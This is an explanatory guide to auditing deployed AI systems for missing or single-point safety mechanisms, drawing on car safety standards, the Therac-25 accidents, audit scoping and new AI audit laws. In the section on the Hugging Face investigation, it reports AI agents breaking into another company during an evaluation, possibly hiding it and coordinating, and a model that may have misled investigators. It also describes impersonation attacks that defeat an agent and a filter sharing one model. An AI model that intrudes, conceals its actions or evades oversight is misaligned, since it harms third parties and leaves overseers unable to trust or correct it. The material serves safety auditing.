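# Auditing deployed AI systems for safety mechanisms that are missing or have no backup

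## What counts as a missing safety mechanism or one without a backup

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, inside or outside the company that built it, together with what its operator has put around it: the prompt that instructs it, the tools it can call, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the monitors that record its actions, and the people who approve those actions or can halt them. The system's safety depends on all of these parts. A language model with write access to a customer database can do much more damage than the same model drafting replies for a clerk to send, and tests of the model alone will not show the difference.

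An audit looks for safety mechanisms that should exist but do not, and for harms that only one mechanism prevents. Much of the vocabulary comes from older branches of engineering. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which defines the terms used in the ISO 26262 standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, uses "audit" only for examining a process and "assessment" for examining the product. Auditors of AI systems usually have to do both, because a filter is part of the product and a human approval step is a process.

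An audit starts from hazards, which are states or actions of the system that can lead to a specified harm. A safety mechanism is anything that prevents, detects, stops or reverses a hazard. For example, a permission check can prevent one by refusing a database write unless the customer has logged in, and a monitor can detect one by flagging an unusual run of refunds. A switch can stop one by cutting the agent off from its tools, and a backup copy can reverse one by letting staff restore overwritten records. When several mechanisms guard against the same hazard, engineers also call them layers. Mechanisms with different functions cannot always replace each other. Staff can restore an overwritten address, but no mechanism can reverse a leak of private data once a stranger has read it.

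### An invented example

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model as its support agent. The model can read customer accounts, change addresses and issue refunds. The shop's protection depends on the harm.

| Harm | What the shop has against it |
| --- | --- |
| A refund goes to the wrong person | A rule in the prompt, and an identity check in the refund code |
| The agent changes an address for the wrong person | A rule in the prompt |
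| The agent discloses another customer's data | A rule in the prompt, and a filter built on the same model |
| A faulty action repeats across thousands of accounts | An hourly report; nothing stops the agent automatically |

The rule in the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. The identity check is ordinary program code, so it blocks the payment whenever the person asking does not match the account, regardless of what text the model has produced.

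### Four findings

A mechanism is missing when the hazards, a rule or the developer's own claims require it but it does not exist, or when it exists but is not connected to the system. The shop is missing an automatic stop. Its hourly report shows a runaway action, but an agent that can alter thousands of accounts within the hour may finish before anyone reads the report. The missing stop counts as a finding even if no regulation requires one, because the damage can happen so quickly.

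A mechanism that exists but does not work is a different finding from a missing one. For example, the shop's refund code might call the identity check and then pay out whatever the result. The check would appear on the architecture diagram and in the logs but prevent nothing. A mechanism can also fail partially. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, gives "residual fault" as the car industry's term for the part of a fault that a safety mechanism does not cover. If a filter catches 60 disclosures out of 100, the auditor should record the 40 it misses, because an entry that reads "filter: present" would leave them out.

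For the address change, the prompt rule is the sole mechanism against the harm, meaning the only one that works. It may be a very good rule, but if it fails, the harm gets through. If the identity check in the refund code turns out not to work, the prompt rule is also the sole mechanism against wrong refunds, and counting the boxes on the diagram would miss this.

The shop looks better protected against disclosing another customer's data, because it has both a rule and a filter. Redundancy means that at least two mechanisms are present, each of which would prevent the harm alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the word in nearly this sense for AI alignment techniques, and they point out that layers which always fail under the same conditions protect no better than one layer. The shop therefore also needs independence, which means that the failure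 of one mechanism must not make the failure of another more likely. Its filter runs on the same model as the agent, so a customer who poses as a member of staff and gets past the agent has a fair chance of getting past the filter with the same wording. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness defeats several mechanisms together. Only testing can show whether this happens in the shop, and until then the filter is an unproven backup.

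Auditors could borrow a rule from car makers when judging whether a safety mechanism has a backup. Under ISO's definitions, a manufacturer can meet a safety goal by placing redundant requirements on several elements, and can hold each to a less stringent level than a single element would need, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

An auditor can record all this compactly using fault-tree analysis, which traces a harm back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. A cut set is a set of mechanisms whose joint failure allows the harm. The cut set for the wrong address change contains only the prompt rule, while the one for the wrong refund contains the prompt rule and the identity check. The auditor can then use the cut sets to work out the margin, which is the smallest number of further mechanisms that must fail before harm exceeds an agreed level.

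### Single-point and latent failure

A single-point failure occurs when the only mechanism preventing a harm fails and nothing else prevents it. Under ISO 26262, car makers measure their hardware against single-point faults and, separately, against latent faults. A latent fault would cause harm only in combination with another fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set time. Microchip describes the combination that should worry an auditor most, in which one fault affects a part that matters for safety and a second affects the mechanism meant to deal with the first.

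*Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) illustrates the difference with a power-steering unit from the supplier Thyssenkrupp. A sensor that stops is easy to deal with, because the unit can always detect the stop. A sensor that drifts still seems to work while its output is wrong, and only a comparison with other sensors will reveal the error, so the design takes a majority vote among redundant sensors. But if two sensors drift, they outvote the good one, and the error reaches the controller undetected.

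The same thing can happen in the shop without any hardware. Suppose that a software update breaks the identity check in March. The prompt rule goes on turning the wrong people away, no refund goes astray, no customer complains, and by September the staff regard six clean months as proof that both layers work. The clean months show only that at least one of them did, or that nobody tried. Then somebody finds a wording that gets past the prompt rule, and the first visible sign of the fault from March is missing money. Auditors look for such cases by ablation, that is, by switching off a mechanism in a test copy to see what the others still prevent. (Hidden weakness is common enough in AI engineering that Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, treat it as a general trait of the field's shortcuts.)

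The car industry's terms for faults suit AI systems better than its failure rates do. ISO 26262 applies its single-point and latent-fault measures to hardware, where parts fail at random at rates engineers can estimate. A prompt rule fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

### The Therac-25

Both kinds of failure appear in the Therac-25 accidents, which are among the best documented in computing. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence.

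The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier worked with a French company on the Therac-20. That machine's hardware could run without the computer, which only added convenience. Independent protective circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks blocked operation unless the machine was in a safe configuration. For the Therac-25, AECL made the computer responsible for more of these safety checks and decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware mechanisms, though it reused some of the older software.

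In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She was experienced, and she corrected the letter and started the treatment so quickly that the software could leave its data-entry phase before registering the correction. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. The console showed an underdose, 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, and the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manual did not explain. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused, and the patient felt a second shock. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keys led to a second accident at the clinic, and that patient died in May. AECL's engineers had spent a day on the machine after the first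 accident but did not reproduce the fault. After the second, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the speed of editing triggered it.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the same error on a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students began, fuses blew and breakers tripped, perhaps three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that the blown fuses coincided with certain editing sequences, and that the cause was the same bug found at Tyler. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

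So the fault had been present in a working medical machine, where an interlock blocked its effects. Nobody had read the tripped breakers as a sign that the software had failed and the last layer had caught the failure. When AECL moved the code into a machine without those circuits, the same fault became a single-point failure. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. This applies directly to a company that moves a model with a good record in one product into another with fewer guards.

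The Therac-25 also had safety mechanisms that did not work. Ion chambers measured the dose, but the concentrated beam saturated them, so they indicated a low dose and the operator saw an underdose on her screen. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the machine was a fault tree that left out residual software errors, so it did not examine the software, which bore nearly all the responsibility for safety. The tree did assign a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. AECL made another numerical claim after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, when it blamed a microswitch, modified the machine and said that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima,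 Washington, later developed unexplained burns, the hospital's physicist took that claim as a reason to rule out a malfunction.

In their investigation, Leveson and Turner argue that designers should treat software as a single component and never give it sole responsibility for safety. By the same reasoning, auditors of AI systems should count a prompt rule and a filter that run on the same model as one component until tests show otherwise. Even a separate device may not be an independent backup. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years on, Leveson observes that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so the failure a backup is meant to catch can also disable it.

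The repairs to the Therac-25 followed this logic. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in February 1987 and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, whose position must match the type of beam. AECL also added a circuit that halts the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. A later review, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, explains why AECL added two more interlocks. Inspectors had read the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection and found no improper path through it, but they still had little confidence in the code because it was complex and their time was short. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, without changing the machine's basic design.

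### Why engineers put little trust in the model

Inspectors could read the Therac-25's code, but a neural network has nothing comparable for them to read. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from this problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They define assurance as having good reasons to believe that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Tests alone cannot support such a strong claim. A run of 10,000 test prompts without a failure rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and only if the prompts resemble real use. In aircraft or railway signalling, engineers supply the remaining evidence from a near-complete understanding of how the system works inside. They cannot do this for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training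 on examples and its inner workings are opaque.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore choose fault tolerance as the main strategy for AI over fault avoidance, which means building the component so that it does not go wrong. In their terms, a fault is a cause, such as a gap in the shop's prompt rule. An error is the incorrect internal state that follows, such as treating a stranger as the account's owner. A failure is the departure from expected behaviour, such as sending the refund to the stranger. As long as the identity check works, it keeps the error from becoming a failure. It needs no trust in the model and is simple enough for conventional engineers to verify. If guards like this fail as well, the system should fail safely, as a faulty train does by stopping. The shop lacks the automatic stop that would do this.

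Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with one that seeks confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and built-in guardrails. They grant that both have merit and that real systems fall somewhere between. Compromise is necessary because some guards need AI. Code can check that the person asking matches the account before an address change as easily as before a refund, but it is much harder to tell without a language model whether free text reveals something about another customer. For such cases they propose adding further guards on top of the AI-based one, each simpler than the last or different in kind, until the final one is conventional. In the shop, that final guard might be a permission check that stops the agent from accessing other customers' records.

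Guards of this sort deal with a component that fails. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst accidents came from components that each worked as specified and interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, often because the analysts had drawn the system's boundary too narrowly.

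## Setting the scope of the audit

An auditor, like a designer, can draw a system's boundary too narrowly. If the scope leaves out the place where a mechanism is missing, the auditor may run every test correctly and still give the system a clean report. Setting the scope means deciding where the system ends, which hazards count, what access the auditor gets and which period the findings cover. It also matters who makes those decisions, and who may publish or redact the report.

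### Where the system ends

The narrowest audit covers only the model. It costs the least because the auditor needs little more than access to the model's API (the interface through which other programs call it). The results are also of some use to every other company that uses the same model. A wider audit covers the whole deployed system. The widest covers the whole organisation, including systems that outsiders never see and how managers decide what to release.

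Suppose the shop hires an auditor to test the model alone, using the shop's prompt but none of its code. The auditor poses as a stranger in 400 conversations, asking for a refund on another customer's order in 200 of them and for a change to another customer's address in the other 200. The model complies with 12 requests of each kind, so the auditor reports both risks as 6 per cent. A second auditor then repeats the conversations on a test copy of the full system, and also runs the agent in a faulty loop that changes 50 addresses a minute.

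| Harm | Model alone | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund to the wrong person | 12 of 200 | 0 of 200, because the identity check blocks all 12 |
| Address change for the wrong person | 12 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Faulty action repeated across accounts | Not tested | 3,000 accounts in the hour between two reports |

The first auditor overstated the risk of a wrong refund, because the identity check is outside the model. The same auditor missed the absent stop altogether, since no number of separate conversations can show that nothing would interrupt a loop. A shop that trusted the first report might spend its money on refunds, which already have a backup, and leave the loop alone. (The second audit has a weakness too. Only 12 requests got as far as the identity check, and 12 successes out of 12 rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 22 per cent. The auditor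 should read the check's code as well.)

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Their proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit of audit and to examine its computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems.

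They describe several ways a narrower audit can go wrong, most of which could also happen at the shop. An auditor may examine the safest product and miss a riskier one. For example, the shop's staff might have an internal tool, built on the same model, that edits accounts in bulk. The configuration may also change after the tests, as when an engineer relaxes a filter or adds a tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. And a company may protect its public interface well while leaving the assets behind it exposed. For a developer, those assets include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without any of the company's filters. For the shop, the equivalent is the password the agent uses to log in to the customer database.

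The case for auditing the whole company is strongest for developers, who run many models at once and can use a dangerous one internally without releasing it. It is weaker for the shop, which has one agent and perhaps one staff tool. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other people's models, but they say that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and that high-risk uses also need their own assessment. The shop's auditor should therefore cover the deployed system and anything else that shares its model or permissions, and should ask the supplier for any existing audit of the model.

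### Which hazards count

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk. Intentional misuse covers use of the system to do harm, such as committing fraud or making weapons. Unintended system behaviour covers harmful actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. Information security covers stealing or tampering with models and data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

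They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list fits past incidents, but it doesn't show that the list will fit future ones. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

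A shorter list lets the auditor test each hazard more thoroughly, but the auditor may then overlook a missing safety mechanism. Suppose the shop's manager worries mostly about fraud and limits the audit to misuse. The audit still covers the wrong refund, the wrong address and the leak of another customer's data, because an impostor can cause them. It leaves out the runaway action, which needs no attacker, so the auditor has no reason to look for an automatic stop. The auditor can save time more safely by listing every hazard and marking the untested ones, so that readers do not assume the system passed on those.

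The auditor also needs a standard for judging each hazard. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to verify the company's claims in each category and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice. The evaluation is essential for finding missing mechanisms. The shop never claimed to have an automatic stop, so an auditor who only checked its claims would find them all true.

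### What access the auditor gets

An auditor with access only to the shop's chat window can see that a refund did not go through but not why. The model may have refused, or it may have agreed and the identity check may have blocked the payment. Both cases look the same from outside, so the auditor cannot tell how many safeguards there are. Logs would show which safeguard stopped the refund. To learn whether the other would have stopped it too, the auditor needs a test copy of the system in which the first can be turned off (ablation).

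Companies have good reasons to limit access. Someone could steal code, customer records or model weights from an auditor's laptop, and privacy law may restrict what a company can share. Companies preparing a merger handle similar risks by letting a small, separate team read confidential files in a closed environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They add that the company must not be able to watch or influence the tests, since it could otherwise prepare for them.

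How much an audit can find depends on this access and on the time spent. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can trust the result.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safety measures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
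| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
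| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards and selective disclosure | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor works mainly through an API, can turn on or off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can remove and examine all the safety measures, read samples of logs, and interview staff in several departments. AAL-3 adds full access to the models and authority to examine any system or decision. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several independent audit teams. It is meant to assure even a party that expects cheating, as in arms treaty verification.

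Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) In their summary, they describe both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In the body of the paper, they call AAL-3 at least "very difficult today" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but marked both dates as uncertain.

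Their cost estimates, which they call rough, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. A shop will not pay that for one support agent, but it can still use the levels to describe what kind of evidence a finding rests on. An auditor working to AAL-1 would read in the shop's documents that the refund code checks identity and would probably accept that, while one working to AAL-2 would find out whether the check blocks anything. Ablation also mostly needs AAL-2 access, because permission checks and automatic stops are not classifiers.

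### Which period the findings describe

The simplest audit examines the system on a single date. It is cheap and clear, but it goes out of date quickly. If the shop's auditor tests the identity check in February and an update breaks it in March, people may still quote the February report in September. An auditor can instead examine logs from a longer period, which may show that a mechanism failed for a while and recovered. Another option is to continue monitoring after the audit, which costs more and is more intrusive.

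Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the effort to how fast each thing changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough look once or twice a year may do. A new release or a serious incident calls for a review of its own, and software should watch the configuration all the time. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. In the shop, the entry for the identity check would name the software version that the auditor tested. (The events that should trigger a new audit come up again with the checking of repairs.)

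A short audit period can also keep the auditor from noticing that a mechanism is missing. An agent that runs away once every few months may do nothing unusual in a two-week window, and the auditor will see 336 hourly reports without an alarm. Like the six clean months of refunds, those reports are no evidence that anything would stop a runaway.

### Who decides, and who may publish

The company knows its own system best, so it is a natural choice to draft the scope. But it also has the strongest interest in leaving things out, and even honest managers tend to offer the parts they have documented well. An auditor who sets the scope alone avoids these problems but may overlook systems that nobody mentioned. A regulator can set one minimum scope for all companies, which makes reports comparable but will fit some companies badly.

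Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria and to widen the scope when a finding warrants it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. The shop could put this in its contract as a single clause, under which the report lists the staff tool as unprotected if the auditor asks for its permissions and does not get them.

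METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that had a company-wide scope and depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk that agents inside these companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved any of that information for release. Readers therefore could not tell whether a company had withdrawn because the findings looked bad.

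METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It still stands by its conclusions.

Some redaction is justified because attackers could exploit a public statement that nothing stops the shop's agent automatically. But if the shop removes that statement without marking the omission, customers will think the agent passed the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the executives and in some cases the regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The shop should at least state publicly which hazard the missing passage concerns, and somebody with the power to order a repair should read the original.

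### A narrow scope: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so the case shows how each scoping decision limits what investigators can find.

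On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, found through a simple search for agents that had taken part in the communication under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. If they had stopped after the original two days,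 they would have published a weaker account without readers being able to tell.

The period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI requested. The scope excluded related incidents during training, which went back to May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

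The investigators also had to leave aside whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreement further excluded the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and the effectiveness of the safeguards. The last exclusion matters most when looking for missing mechanisms, because it meant the investigators could describe what the agents did but had no mandate to establish what should have stopped them, whether it existed, or whether it had a backup.

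They received about 1.2 million entries of agent communication and 1,300 transcripts, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but not fetch it themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it under changed conditions. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either. Because there was so much to read, they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

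OpenAI agreed at the outset that the report could describe the high-level scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and the report had to state at the top whether any important redactions were unmarked. According to that statement, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

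Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some denied that the report was independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether the same people would get access again. They asked for access and editorial freedom closer to those of air-accident investigators. In OpenAI's favour, it extended the visits twice when the first data proved insufficient, and an outside account with these limits is better than the company's account alone. The objection to the scope is harder to answer, because the redaction statement covers only the conclusions that the investigators had permission to reach and cannot make up for questions they were not allowed to ask.

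### What the law requires

Illinois has the strongest independent audit requirement in the United States, under SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the comparable laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) do not require independent audits.

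The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A safety framework is the document in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer qualifies as large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

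The boundary is fairly wide. The framework must cover internal use of the models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The range of hazards is much narrower. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. All four of the shop's harms fall far below these thresholds, and the shop trains no models in any case.

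The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy.

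Such an audit can find that a developer has not met the commitments in its framework. It is less suited to finding that a mechanism is missing when the framework never mentioned it. The Act requires developers to describe their approach to mitigations but largely lets them choose which ones to use, so a developer could comply without having an automatic stop. An auditor could report that gap as part of the assessment of internal controls, but the Act does not clearly require it.

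California has taken a voluntary route. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a flexible framework under which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems and models. His office says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item reposted by McNerney's office. Newsom also signed AB 1405 on 9 September, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The two laws mainly govern who may audit AI systems and do not require every developer to be audited.

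The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, covers a wider range of hazards than California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers emergent social harms. They find that the two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out emergent social harms. A developer that used only the state laws to set the scope of its audit could therefore miss that a chatbot has no safeguard for users at risk of self-harm.

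At the federal level, the only commitment is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois Act forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. But it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many missing mechanisms can lose the next year's contract.

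In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license verification organisations, and developers would opt in, partly in return for protection from some lawsuits. The organisations would compete for clients, who would favour the fastest and cheapest. Scholl thinks this pressure will ruin any market in audits, and he expects the organisations to deliver only the minimum that the government demands.

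Scholl's main evidence is the conduct of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient competitor. Government certification did not keep the agencies strict, because any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them, while a strict agency would have lost business at once. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI may even prefer a lightly audited product, since they do not bear all the harm it might cause.

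Brundage and colleagues share much of this worry. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to expose fraud, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to be accredited and overseen by a body modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This body could inspect an auditor's work and withdraw its accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

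Accreditation alone does not answer Scholl's objection, because the rating agencies had the equivalent. Inspection might, because an inspector who repeats part of an audit can catch a lenient auditor before anything goes wrong, whereas the agencies were penalised only after the loans failed. If the shop's auditor had certified the system without asking about a stop, an inspector could discover this from the working papers in an afternoon. How well inspection works depends on how often inspectors check and whether they are willing to withdraw a licence. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

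Assigning auditors at random would remove the reward for leniency more directly. Scholl mentions random assignment as part of the remedy discussed for rating agencies and objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to produce better tests. By his own argument, though, competition would produce mostly speed and low prices, so losing it may do little harm.

An auditor who refuses payment can still depend on the company being audited. METR and Redwood took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and needed its consent to enter the building. An auditor who relies on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access, such as the one in Illinois, removes part of that dependence.

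### Internal audit as an alternative

A company can also audit itself. Its staff know which systems exist, can read everything without a confidentiality agreement, and can look again next week. An outside audit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues describe could easily cost the shop more than the agent saves.

Internal auditors share assumptions with their colleagues, and a team that has worked for a year without an automatic stop may no longer notice that it is missing. Brundage and colleagues also point to the pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against leaving too much certification to the manufacturer. A large developer in Illinois will not be able to rely on internal audit alone, because the Act requires a third party.

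Smaller operators can combine the two. The internal auditor carries out most of the audit and reports to someone other than the manager who runs the agent. An outsider then checks a sample, much as an AAL-2 auditor reproduces some of a company's own evaluations. In the shop, the outsider might rerun 40 of the 400 conversations in a day. The outsider should review the audit's scope first, because all 40 results could match the report even if nobody had ever looked for a stop mechanism.

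## Listing the mechanisms the system should have

An auditor can examine the shop's prompt rule, identity check, filter and hourly report, but nothing in the code shows that an automatic stop is missing. The auditor can discover that only by comparing the system with a list of the mechanisms it should have, so somebody has to write that list first.

The auditor can derive the list of mechanisms from the system's hazards, take it from published baselines and law, or collect what the developer and operator have claimed about the system. It makes sense to begin with hazard analysis, which takes the most work but is the only approach that starts from what this particular system can do.

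### Working from the hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. Its premise is that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists missing design requirements among the causes STPA can reveal. The steps below follow *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), with the shop as the example.

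The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system cannot accept. At the shop, customers could lose money or goods, strangers could see private data, and the shop itself could lose money. The hazards come next, and in STPA they must be states of the whole system. "Filter failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which hides what the danger is. The shop's four harms give four hazards, the last of which is "the agent changes accounts faster than staff can notice and stop it".

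The auditor then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as that the agent must not change accounts faster than staff can notice and stop it. A second constraint requires that, if the agent does so anyway, something detects the excess and halts it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) adds a third kind of constraint for recovery, which here means restoring the altered accounts. None of these constraints should name a solution yet, because the first one the auditor thinks of may not be the best.

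The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. At the shop, the support manager is at the top, the agent in the middle and the customer accounts at the bottom. Commands run downwards. The manager writes the agent's prompt and can revoke its database password, and the agent changes addresses and issues refunds. Feedback runs upwards. The agent receives the result of each change it makes, and the manager receives the hourly report. A downward arrow means only that one part can give commands to another, so the diagram does not assume that the model obeys its prompt.

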